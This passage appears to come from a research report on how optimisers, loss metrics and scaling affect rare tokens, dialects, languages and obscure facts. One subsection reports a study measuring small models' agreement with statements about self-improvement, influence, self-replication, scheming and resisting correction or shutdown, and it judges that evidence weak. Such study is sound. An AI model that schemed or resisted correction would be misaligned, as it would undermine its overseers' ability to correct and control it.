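Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient of the average loss. Each token counts toward that gradient in proportion to its frequency, so parameters that matter only for a rare token hardly move.

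Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem. Each token k has a frequency π_k and one parameter w_k, whose best value is zero, and the loss is the sum of π_k w_k²/2 over all tokens. With a step size α, the parameter after t steps is

w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)^t w_k(0)

If the most common token makes up 5 percent of the text, a step size of 20 fits it in a single step. For a token that occurs once in a million, the same step size reduces the error by only 0.002 percent per step, so halving the error takes about 35,000 steps. A larger step size would speed this up, but above 40 it would make the common token overshoot further with each step.

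Adam, the optimiser used in some form to train most language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. In the toy problem, the frequency π_k is a factor in both the gradient and the estimate, so it cancels, and rare tokens progress as fast as common ones.

Kunstner and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. They split the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group.

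To check that frequency was the cause, they took a standard dataset of handwritten digits, on which gradient descent and Adam both normally work well, and added about 10,000 new classes with 5 images each. The 10 original classes had about 5,000 images each, so the rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. Gradient descent was still slow in some experiments that used the whole dataset at every step, so the problem isn't just that small random batches often miss the rare classes.

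This failure did show up in the average loss. Gradient descent was slow on all the rare tokens at once, and together they have a lot of weight in the average, even though each one has almost none.

### Where Adam leaves rare tokens

Adam speeds up progress on rare tokens, but it can settle on the wrong probabilities for them. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, worked out why. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Take a rare token with frequency q, and ignore context, so that the model always gives it the same probability p. Wherever the token doesn't occur, training pushes its score down in proportion to p. Wherever it does occur, training pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p. Under plain gradient descent, the two balance when

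q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p

which means that p = q. The model ends up with the right frequency.

Adam's estimate of the gradient's size jumps when the token appears, and dividing by this large number weakens the upward push. The estimate then decays until the token appears again, so Adam magnifies the small downward pushes more and more. They now balance at a probability below q. For a token that appears once every N steps, Kar's approximate result is

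p/q = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = N(1 − β₂)

Adam's estimate lasts roughly 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps when β₂ is 0.95. At that setting, a token that appears every 20 steps gets about 77 percent of the probability it should have. One that appears every 100 steps gets about 22 percent, and one that appears every 200 steps gets about 3 percent. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it weakens the upward and downward pushes equally.

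The formula assumes that tokens appear at regular intervals and leaves out momentum, the part of Adam that averages recent gradients. In Kar's simulations, momentum made little difference. Random timing made the bias considerably worse for the rarest tokens, because some gaps between appearances are much longer than average.

Kar then trained a small language model on artificial data with known probabilities. With β₂ = 0.95, the model assigned tokens that appeared in fewer than about one batch in 20 a probability that was, on average, about a fifteenth of their true frequency. With β₂ = 0.999, it assigned them about 94 percent of their true frequency. The loss on new data fell only from 3.60 to 3.54 nats, and Kar did not determine how much of that drop came from rare tokens.

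In this experiment, plain gradient descent reached the lowest loss, 3.47 nats. Kunstner and colleagues' result concerns how fast an optimiser makes progress on rare tokens, while Kar studied where it settles, so the two findings don't conflict. On a small artificial problem, gradient descent had enough time to settle.

The bias depends on how many steps pass between a token's appearances, so large batches reduce it. According to the formula, in a pretraining run with 4 million tokens per batch and β₂ = 0.95, a token would have to be rarer than one in 80 million to lose more than about a quarter of its probability. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches. With 4,096 tokens per batch, the threshold is about one in 80,000, and a substantial part of a typical vocabulary would be rarer than that. Nobody knows yet whether the effect is large enough to matter in large models, and Kar leaves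 that question open.

Muon, a newer optimiser, seems to help models learn rare facts. Models store many facts in the same parameter matrices. The gradient for each matrix combines many directions, and the largest are those for common facts. Muon makes all the directions in an update about equally large. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), using invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on questions about the common people. On the rare people, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did clearly better than Adam.

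Muon also lowered the average loss on ordinary web text, from 3.92 to 3.57 nats in a 160-million-parameter model. The size of that gap may partly reflect how well Wang and colleagues tuned each optimiser, but Muon did better on both average loss and rare facts. Testing only the people who appeared often in the data would have shown no difference between the three optimisers. Developers who use Muon usually still train the output layer with a version of Adam, so the bias that Kar describes could remain.

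### When gains on some tokens cost others

An optimiser can't lower the loss on every token at once if different tokens need opposite changes to the same parameters. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that this conflict becomes severe early in training. In each of their models, which ranged from 14 million to 472 million parameters, the loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after roughly 5,000 steps. They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which the gradients of different tokens increasingly oppose one another, so that lowering the loss on some tokens raises it on others.

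They measured the conflict by taking the change in loss on each token between two points in training, Δℓ_i, and comparing the net change with the total amount of movement:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if gains and losses cancel completely. The average loss changes by M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction.

During the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Together, these shifts shrank the change in average loss from 0.375 to 0.025 nats, a factor of 15. Smaller changes on individual tokens (lower M) account for a factor of 1.5, and greater cancellation (higher D) accounts for a factor of 10. At D = 0.95, every nat of change in one direction is offset by about 0.9 nats in the other, so losses on individual tokens can change a great deal while the average loss curve looks almost flat.

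Some of this movement is temporary. To smooth out short-term noise, Mircea and colleagues compared each step with the step twice as far into training, and they found less cancellation over longer intervals. The OPT models that Xia and colleagues studied also got worse at predicting many tokens for a while and then recovered.

D also doesn't depend on which tokens get worse. Rare tokens may well get worse more often, because the combined gradient mostly reflects common ones, but Mircea and colleagues did not separate tokens by frequency. Gradients from common words in different contexts can also conflict.

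Cancellation affected larger models less. After the slowdown, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9 percent in the smallest model and 2.4 percent in the largest. Mircea and colleagues suggest that more parameters provide more directions in which predictions of several tokens can improve together. This would also help explain why the larger Pythia models got better at common words without getting worse at rare ones.

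### When mean loss rises but answers barely change

In the examples so far, the average loss has been better than the loss on the tail. Guo and colleagues found cases where the average was worse than the loss on most of the model's predictions. In their first experiment, they invented 120 facts about fictional places and other things, and wrote 30 versions of a question and answer for each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 20 versions of each fact and tested it on the other 10.

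Mean loss on the test answers reached its minimum after about four passes through the data. By the twelfth pass it had risen by 60 percent, to 0.35 nats. But between the fifth and twelfth passes, the share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 percent. The median loss fell to about 0.0001 nats, while the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49 nats.

A few answers with very high losses raised the mean. Many came from fill-in-the-blank versions of questions, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____", where the right answer was "Skyhold" but the model predicted a question mark. The model could still answer correctly when the question was worded differently. Most of the increase in mean loss therefore came from trouble with the fill-in-the-blank format and growing overconfidence, with little loss of knowledge.

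### Learning only the likeliest tokens

The second experiment used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. In top-K distillation, the student is trained on only the teacher's K most likely tokens, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. For example, if the teacher's five most likely next tokens after "I like playing" have a total probability of 0.60, including 0.18 for "basketball", then with K = 5 the student's target for "basketball" is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. Its target for "lacrosse", which isn't among the five, is zero.

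Guo and colleagues used their children's-story model, mentioned earlier, as the teacher and trained students of the same size (34 million parameters) on the same stories. They then had Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, rate 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
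| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

As K shrank, the students became better on typical tokens and worse on the hardest ones. Their mean loss rose, but so did their ratings. The top-5 student was rated 0.145 points higher than the student that learned from all tokens (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). Its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error.

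### Measuring whether the averages agree

Guo and colleagues propose a simple warning sign for such cases, called concordance. Concordance is the share of all possible pairs from a set of models that different summaries of the loss rank in the same order.

The table above contains ten pairs. The teacher ranks above both the student that learned from all tokens and the top-40 student, whether by mean or by median. The two measures give different orders for the other eight pairs, so their concordance in this table is 0.2.

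Guo and colleagues calculated the rate of agreement for larger sets that also included earlier checkpoints. Among 18 checkpoints from ordinary training, which differed in model size, learning rate and training time, mean and median agreed on 96 percent of pairs. Among 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its distilled students, they agreed on 51 percent, about the rate expected by chance. When the 95th percentile also had to agree, the figures were 92 and 41 percent.

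In the ordinary runs, mean loss had a rank correlation of −0.98 with the ratings, and median loss did no better. Mean loss is a good guide when all parts of the loss distribution improve together, as they often do when developers train longer or use a larger model. Among the distilled models, the correlation was only −0.19 for mean loss and −0.91 for median loss.

Developers can calculate concordance from losses they already have, without extra tests or human ratings. A low value shows that the distribution of losses has changed shape, but not which summary to trust. A high value doesn't guarantee that rare groups are unharmed.

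### Is the median a better guide?

The fact-learning experiment is evidence against replacing the mean loss with the median. The mean was lowest after four passes, when the model was also most accurate, with 87.7 percent of answers correct. The median was lowest after twelve passes, when accuracy had fallen to 84.8 percent. Over the whole run, the median correlated better with the failure rate, probably because both fell steeply in the first few passes. But once most answers were nearly certain, the median kept improving while the model got slightly worse.

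The story ratings have a different weakness. Guo and colleagues restricted the distilled models to their 40 most likely tokens at each step of writing the stories, so whatever a model had unlearned about less likely tokens could hardly affect the text. The ratings covered coherence, grammar, creativity and overall quality, and a children's story can score well on all four without containing any rare facts.

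The teacher gave the right token a probability below 1 in 22,000 (a loss above 10 nats) on 0.4 percent of tokens, while the top-5 student did so on 2.9 percent. These tokens might be unusual but harmless word choices in a children's story, but in a medical text they could include the name of the right drug.

Guo and colleagues repeated the distillation on educational web text, with 150-million-parameter students and a 355-million-parameter teacher. The top-5 student had a slightly lower median loss than its teacher (2.39 against 2.46 nats) but a much higher mean (4.20 against 3.25). They recommend keeping the mean for judging how well a model's probabilities match real text, including those of rare tokens. Their models are all small, so the size of these effects in current large models is uncertain.

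Low losses on most tokens can also be misleading in another way. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on two sets of worked solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. One set of solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and the other from gpt-oss-120b, both openly available reasoning models. All the solutions reached the right answer.

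Training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 nats on the DeepSeek solutions but only to about 0.6 on the others. Yet all four models scored lower on average across five mathematics benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek solutions than after training on the others. The gap was about 5 percentage points for three of the models and 21 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These losses come from different texts, so they don't directly compare two models on the same test. But they show how little a large number of easy tokens may matter. After training, one of the models had a loss below 0.1 nats on about 75 percent of the DeepSeek tokens. Many of the high-loss tokens were words such as "Perhaps", "Thus" and "Wait", where a solution changes direction or draws a conclusion. Li and colleagues found that the DeepSeek solutions often started on alternative approaches without following them through, and that the fine-tuned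 models learned to do the same. Removing the solutions that branched most often raised average scores by up to 3.6 percentage points.

With 75 percent easy tokens, the median loss would lie close to zero and reveal almost nothing about the hard ones.

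## Gaps between subjects, dialects and groups as compute grows

More compute lowers a model's average loss, but it doesn't help every subject, dialect or language equally. If loss falls more slowly on one group of texts than on the rest, that group's relative disadvantage grows with each larger model, even while its own loss keeps falling. To detect this, researchers must measure the loss on each group separately at several amounts of compute.

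### Loss by domain

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) collected test text from 16 sources and split it into 546 domains of English and code, using labels that came with the text, such as the name of a Reddit forum or a program's file extension. Two domains are tweets in African-American English and tweets in White-aligned English, which earlier researchers had sorted automatically using location and census data. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain because perplexity varies more between small samples.

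They also trained six models with 1 billion parameters in the same way, each on a different public dataset. More parameters or more training tokens improved perplexity on nearly all domains. However, models trained only on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not improve steadily on some domains as they saw more text.

A model's loss on a domain may not measure what the domain's name suggests. One model had a perplexity of 14 (a loss of 2.6 nats) on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 (12.9 nats) on another that overlapped with it. Guessing at random among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the model did worse than random guessing on the second collection. Magnusson and colleagues caution that such differences can come from how the text was prepared, so a high loss on physics papers doesn't prove that a model has learned little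 physics.

### The ratio of two power laws

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple way to track such gaps. They choose one group as a baseline and assume that its loss and the loss of another group both follow power laws in compute, C:

L_base(C) = k_base C^(−β_base)

L_group(C) = k_group C^(−β_group)

The exponents β are the rates of improvement. Dividing the second loss by the first gives another power law:

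G(C) = L_group(C) / L_base(C) = γ C^Δβ

where γ = k_group / k_base and Δβ = β_base − β_group.

Suppose the group starts with a higher loss than the baseline, so that G is above 1. If Δβ is negative, the group improves faster and the relative gap narrows. If Δβ is zero, the group's loss stays the same percentage above the baseline. If Δβ is positive, the relative gap widens.

One measurement at one model size gives G but not Δβ. If two dialects both have a loss 5 percent above that of US English at 10^20 operations, and Δβ is 0.003 for one and −0.003 for the other, their gaps at 10^24 operations will be 7.9 and 2.1 percent. A single measurement also can't show how much of a gap, if any, arises because one set of texts is harder to predict than another. Held and colleagues argue that the rate of improvement measures the effect of scale on a group more directly.

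That argument has a weakness, because their law leaves out the loss floor. Suppose the loss on US English falls from 1.10 to 0.90 bits per byte as compute grows a hundredfold, and the loss on another dialect stays 0.055 bits higher because its texts are slightly less predictable. The model has learned both equally well, yet the relative gap has grown from 5.0 to 6.1 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting a separate floor for each group, as *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) does for seven programming languages, but that takes more training runs and makes the fit less certain.

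### Exam subjects

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text. The Common Pile contains openly licensed and public-domain text, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC combines web pages with synthetic rewordings of them. The researchers used compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. For each budget, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and used the best combination of model size and amount of text for their curves.

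Their first test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. They measured the loss on the correct answer and used science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. The table shows how far the other subjects lagged behind STEM at 10^18 and 10^20 operations.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other, including health and business |
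|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0 | 8% → 0 |

All the gaps narrowed, whichever dataset the models were trained on. With Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM and from 3.16 to 1.61 on the humanities. The implied rates of improvement are 0.098 for STEM and 0.146 for the humanities, a difference (Δβ) of about −0.048.

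A power law doesn't level off when the ratio reaches 1, however. If this one continued, the humanities would catch up with STEM at about 2 × 10^20 operations and then pull ahead. "Convergence" fairly describes the range that Held and colleagues measured, but their formula doesn't predict that the subjects will stay equal.

Part of the convergence may also come from the multiple-choice format. The researchers showed the models all the answer options before scoring the correct one, and learning to choose among listed options helps in every subject. The four groups are also broad, so a neglected branch of law could fall behind while the humanities as a whole caught up.

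### National varieties of English

For dialects, Held and colleagues used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country. They tested only the written part because the spoken US texts were unavailable. The contributors all had at least a high-school education, so these texts are probably closer to standard English than everyday speech or social media posts are.

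Loss fell for every variety, but at different rates. The table shows how each variety's position relative to US English changed with every tenfold increase in compute, across the three training collections.

| Variety | Change per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Gained 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Singapore | Gained 0 to 0.1% |
| Nigeria | Lost 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | Lost 0.5 to 0.9% |

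These changes are small, but they altered the ranking. With DCLM Baseline, the curves for Canada and Sri Lanka crossed at about 3 × 10^19 operations. Someone who tested only smaller models would have concluded that Canadian English needed more attention than Sri Lankan English. A variety that fell behind by 0.8 percent with each tenfold increase in compute would be about 5 percentage points further behind after another millionfold increase. It is unknown whether the trend continues that far.

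Countries with more English-speaking internet users when the corpus was collected had better slopes. Across ten countries, the correlation was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training collection. A tenfold larger online population was associated with a slope about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better. This is probably because these countries produced more of the web text that models learn from, although Held and colleagues did not measure how much of the training text came from each country.

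A real difference in learning is a more plausible explanation for the slopes than differences in the loss floor. Floor differences could produce slopes of the right size. In the example with a constant gap of 0.055 bits, the dialect loses about 0.55 percent per tenfold increase in compute, which is within the range for both Nigeria and Sri Lanka. But if floors were the main cause, the varieties with the largest initial gaps should also have the worst slopes. Since the slopes correlate with online population, the initial gaps should too, and Held and colleagues found no clear correlation for them.

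Ten countries is a small sample, and those with many English speakers online may differ from the others in wealth or in how closely their English resembles American English. The three correlations also aren't independent tests, because they use the same countries and test texts.

### Bigger models or more text?

Compute can go into a larger model or more training text, and Held and colleagues tested each separately. When they enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between national varieties shifted much as they had in the main experiment. Adding text while keeping the model fixed improved all varieties but hardly changed their gaps with US English.

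If this holds generally, training a small model for longer would leave dialect gaps roughly unchanged. But the fixed model had only 40 million parameters. Common patterns may have used up most of its capacity, so it could learn little about rarer ones from extra text. In the quantization model described earlier, more data lets a sufficiently large model learn rarer patterns, which should change the gaps. The experiment would need to be repeated with a much larger model. The other half of the test is also hard to interpret precisely, because the paper gives the fixed amount of text as 10 billion tokens in one place and about 500 million in another.

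The same method can compare two ways of training on a single test. Held and colleagues compared optimisers and found that Muon clearly outperformed the usual version of Adam in small models, but its advantage shrank as compute grew. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Muon helps small models with rare facts. That benefit could also shrink as compute grows, although Held and colleagues measured only average loss.

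### Agreement with statements about AI risk

The third test used yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had generated with a language model to look for worrying tendencies. Held and colleagues sorted 28 of these tendencies into five groups: self-improvement, influence, self-replication, scheming and incorrigibility (resisting correction or shutdown). They measured the average probability that a model gave to the worrying answer.

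Agreement rose with compute for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming and incorrigibility it stayed flat or fell:

| Training text | Scheming, change per tenfold compute | Incorrigibility, change per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 0.00 points | −0.03 points |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 points | −0.29 points |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 points | −0.39 points |

Held and colleagues conclude that scale increases risks related to capability and influence by default, but not adversarial risks. The evidence is weak. All the probabilities lay between about 49 and 53 percent, so even the largest models answered almost at random. The models were also small and had no post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant. Such a model's answer to "Would you like more influence?" probably reflects how people on the web answer similar questions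 more than what an AI agent would do.

How the wishes are grouped also matters. A wish to become more intelligent against the creators' will counts as self-improvement, though it could equally count as incorrigibility. A wish for power counts as influence, but a wish to acquire power discreetly counts as scheming.

### A group's own data and everyone else's

The relative scaling law describes how a gap changes but not what would close it. An earlier law by Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separates the effect of a group's own training data from that of the whole dataset:

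L_g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks only with more data from group g, the second shrinks with data from any group, and δ_g stays fixed however much data is added. For Nigerian English, the first term might cover local idioms and the names of politicians, while the second would cover most of English grammar.

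At one extreme, developers train a separate model for each group, so other groups' data can't help and τ_g is zero. At the other, group membership has nothing to do with the task, so only the total amount of data matters and σ_g is zero.

Rolf and colleagues then asked which mixture of training data minimises the average loss over the population. If group g makes up a share w_g of the population, its share of the training data should be proportional to

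(w_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If p is 0.5 and σ is the same for all groups, the best mixture gives a group with 0.1 percent of the population about 1 percent of the training data, ten times its share of the population. Compared with a proportional mixture, this lowers the part of the group's loss that depends on its own data by 68 percent, but it lowers the same part of the average loss by only 1.7 percent.

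Under these assumptions, a developer who cares only about the average should still over-represent small groups, because the model learns more from the thousandth example from a small group than from the millionth from a large one. But the average improves so little that a developer could easily miss the benefit.

In experiments with images, book reviews and personal records, average loss also changed little over a wide range of mixtures, while the losses of individual groups often changed considerably.

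Using the law to choose a mixture is harder. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to small samples of book reviews in two genres and calculated the mixture that should give the lowest loss on the worse-off genre. On average, the calculated mixtures worked better than equal or proportional ones and didn't raise the overall loss. But across ten samples, the recommended share for one genre in a dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002 percent to 82 percent. Several very different sets of constants can fit the same measurements almost equally well.

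### When a group's own data makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found a case where the power law did not fit at all. They trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size in which a particular group's share of the images ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The model did about equally well on women's X-rays whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, so there was no power-law trend to fit. For one sex, the fitted value of τ was 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746.

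Accuracy on other groups did depend on their share of the training data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model to recognise toxic comments. The model's accuracy on comments that mention sexual orientation rose as these went from none to all of the fine-tuning data. The slope, averaged over comments with and without such mentions, was 9.4 percentage points. For comments from before and after 2017, it was only 1.3 points, close to the 0.8 for a random split.

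Alloula and colleagues tested whether the groups that benefited most were those with little data, poor initial performance or an unusual balance of right answers. None of these factors consistently explained the results. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally before fine-tuning, measured only between examples with the same right answer. If the representations largely overlap, what the model learns from one group also works for the other.

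They proved a limited version of this. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' representations fall in any given region. If two fine-tuned models differ only in their last layer, their accuracy on a group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. The result covers yes-or-no classification, and nobody has shown that ε predicts which dialects need more pretraining data. Measuring it might still be an easy first check before collecting that data.

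### Languages with little text

Languages show the role of data more clearly, because researchers can train a model on one language at a time. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Separate models trained on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili had nearly parallel loss curves. The curves for Hindi and Swahili flattened only after the models had gone through the available text many times. This suggests that models improve about equally easily on all six languages, and that Hindi and Swahili fall behind mainly because too little text is available.

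Their scaling law replaces the amount of training data with an effective amount. This is the sum of three terms: text in the language itself, text in a few other languages that each have their own weight, and everything else. Repeated text counts for less and less. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model sees D in total, with D larger than U, the effective amount is

U [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

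However many times the model trains on the text, the text's effective size can't exceed U(1 + 1/λ), where U is its original size. If λ were 0.5, for example, repeating the text endlessly would help no more than having three times as much original text. Beyond that limit, only a larger model or text in other languages could lower the loss.

On mixtures of languages that Longpre and colleagues had left out of the fit, the full law, with separate weights for other languages, explained 82 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 66 percent when it treated all other languages alike. Languages helped each other more when they shared a script or belonged to the same family. Adding languages to the training data tended to raise the loss on each one, but by less in larger models.

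Recent systems have considerably narrowed the gap between languages with little text and those with a lot. *M-GATE* (2026) compares translation scores across models by release date. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the first group and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the second. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the first group. Part of the narrowing occurs because scores can't exceed 1, which left the second group little room to improve. Measured from a perfect score, the first group's shortfall went from 3.7 times the second's to 3.3 times, a much smaller change.

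Larger models don't always help languages with little training data. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tests whether an image model picks out the same part of a picture when an English phrase is translated into another language. With a vision component seven times as large, the gap between languages with much and little training data grew from 0.114 to 0.143. Results improved for Arabic and Chinese, which were well represented in the training data, but got worse for Basque and Luxembourgish.

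### Can one metric serve everyone?

All these comparisons apply the same measure to every group. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that this is a problem because a metric reflects the people whose data is in the test set. Larger datasets include more communities, which may disagree about what a good answer is, so the risk that one metric misrepresents how well a model works for some of them grows with the size of the data.

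A model could score equally well for two communities on a measure that only one of them cares about. Diaz and Madaio give the example of software that suggests the next word as someone types. A developer could count the suggestions that people accept, the edits they make or the time they save, and the best choice might differ between a message to a friend and a scientific paper.

If "improving" means a lower loss, the MMLU results count against one of their stronger suggestions, that models may not keep improving for everyone as datasets grow. Loss fell in every subject group, and it also fell for every national variety of English. But MMLU can't test their main argument, because the task is the same in every subject, to pick the correct option from a list. A philosophy teacher might care more about whether a model can give the best objection to its own answer, and a fall in MMLU loss would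 be little evidence of that.

The dialect results don't settle the matter either. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the link between loss on a dialect and usefulness to its speakers is poorly understood. For example, someone in Lagos might want a chatbot to understand Nigerian English but write job applications in British English. Loss on Nigerian texts would then measure only part of what that person needs.

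Diaz and Madaio support their claim that conflicts grow with scale mainly by reasoning from other research, not by measuring it. To test the claim, researchers could ask several communities to choose their own measures of quality, then track each measure across models trained on increasing amounts of data.

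## How recall of rare facts scales with model size and frequency

The loss on a dialect or subject averages over many tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a model knows a particular rare fact. Asking the model questions is a more direct test. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention the same people, places or things as a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Mallen and colleagues (2023) showed that models reliably recall facts only about popular subjects. Later studies measure how frequency and model size combine.

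### References on common and obscure topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the research catalogue OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references for the right title, authors, year, journal and identifier. Correct details raised a reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

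One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the other four compared it with human reviewers. The service and the reviewers agreed on 94 percent of ratings, and the service never accepted a fabricated reference.

For their main analysis, Smith and colleagues used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic and σ is the sigmoid function defined earlier. The table shows what the formula gives for three model sizes.

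| Topic | Works in the catalogue | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,000 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum inside the sigmoid. A topic's S would have to be larger by a factor of 10^(1.48/0.46), or about 1,650, to add as much. Having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the model's size.

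The factor of 1,650 is very rough. Shifting both coefficients by one standard error in opposite directions lowers it to about 600 or raises it to about 5,500. When the researchers scored only whether a model had recalled the exact title of a real work, the coefficients were 2.08 and 0.52, which gives a factor of 10,000.

These figures also don't mean that repeating a fact in the training data hardly helps. S counts works on a topic, not mentions of each fact, and a new paper usually adds new facts as well as repeating old ones. If mentions of a typical fact grew only as the square root of S, 1,650 times as many works would mean only about 41 times as many mentions.

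Model size and topic frequency together explain 60 percent of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics, while size alone explains 42 percent. Smith and colleagues report 74 to 94 percent for size within single model families, but those fits cover only three to six models each. They also appear to use each model's average over all topics, which removes much of the scatter. With that averaging, size explains 79 percent of the variation across all 16 models.

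Training matters too. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although they are the same size.

### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with the interference that superposition causes between concepts. Suppose that a concept's signal grows as f^b, where f is its frequency in the training data, and that the interference is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. The signal-to-noise ratio is then f^b √N, and its logarithm is

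b log f + ½ log N

If f is proportional to a power of S, and N to a power of P, this becomes a weighted sum of log S and log P, like the one in the fitted formula. The sigmoid is just a convenient way to turn that sum into a score between 0 and 1. A straight line fits almost as well, explaining 57 percent of the variation, so the data provide little evidence about the exact shape.

This account could reconcile two ideas from earlier in the report. Liu and colleagues found that interference shrinks for both common and rare features as models get wider. But if rare facts have weaker signals, they are still the last to exceed the interference, much as in the quantization model.

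The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. The smallest models recalled almost nothing and filled in a template instead. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B listed an author named Smith in all 24 topics.

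The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often the topic appeared in training, and the task gets harder as topics get rarer. A model asked about climate change can choose the ten works it recalls best from 1.2 million, but for school dropout in rural areas, ten is nearly a third of the works in the catalogue on that topic. Some of the apparent effect of frequency therefore probably comes from having fewer works to choose from. Because the models choose which works to list, the scores also reflect their most confident answers, and would probably be lower if someone else picked the works and asked for their details.

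The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far above the 405 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit, and each topic score is based on only ten references. The estimate is therefore rough, but it suggests that scaling alone would be a very expensive way to learn the rarest topics.

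### Seven levels of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested a wider range of facts with 1,400 questions, such as when a museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li divided the questions into seven equal tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. None of the landmarks could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

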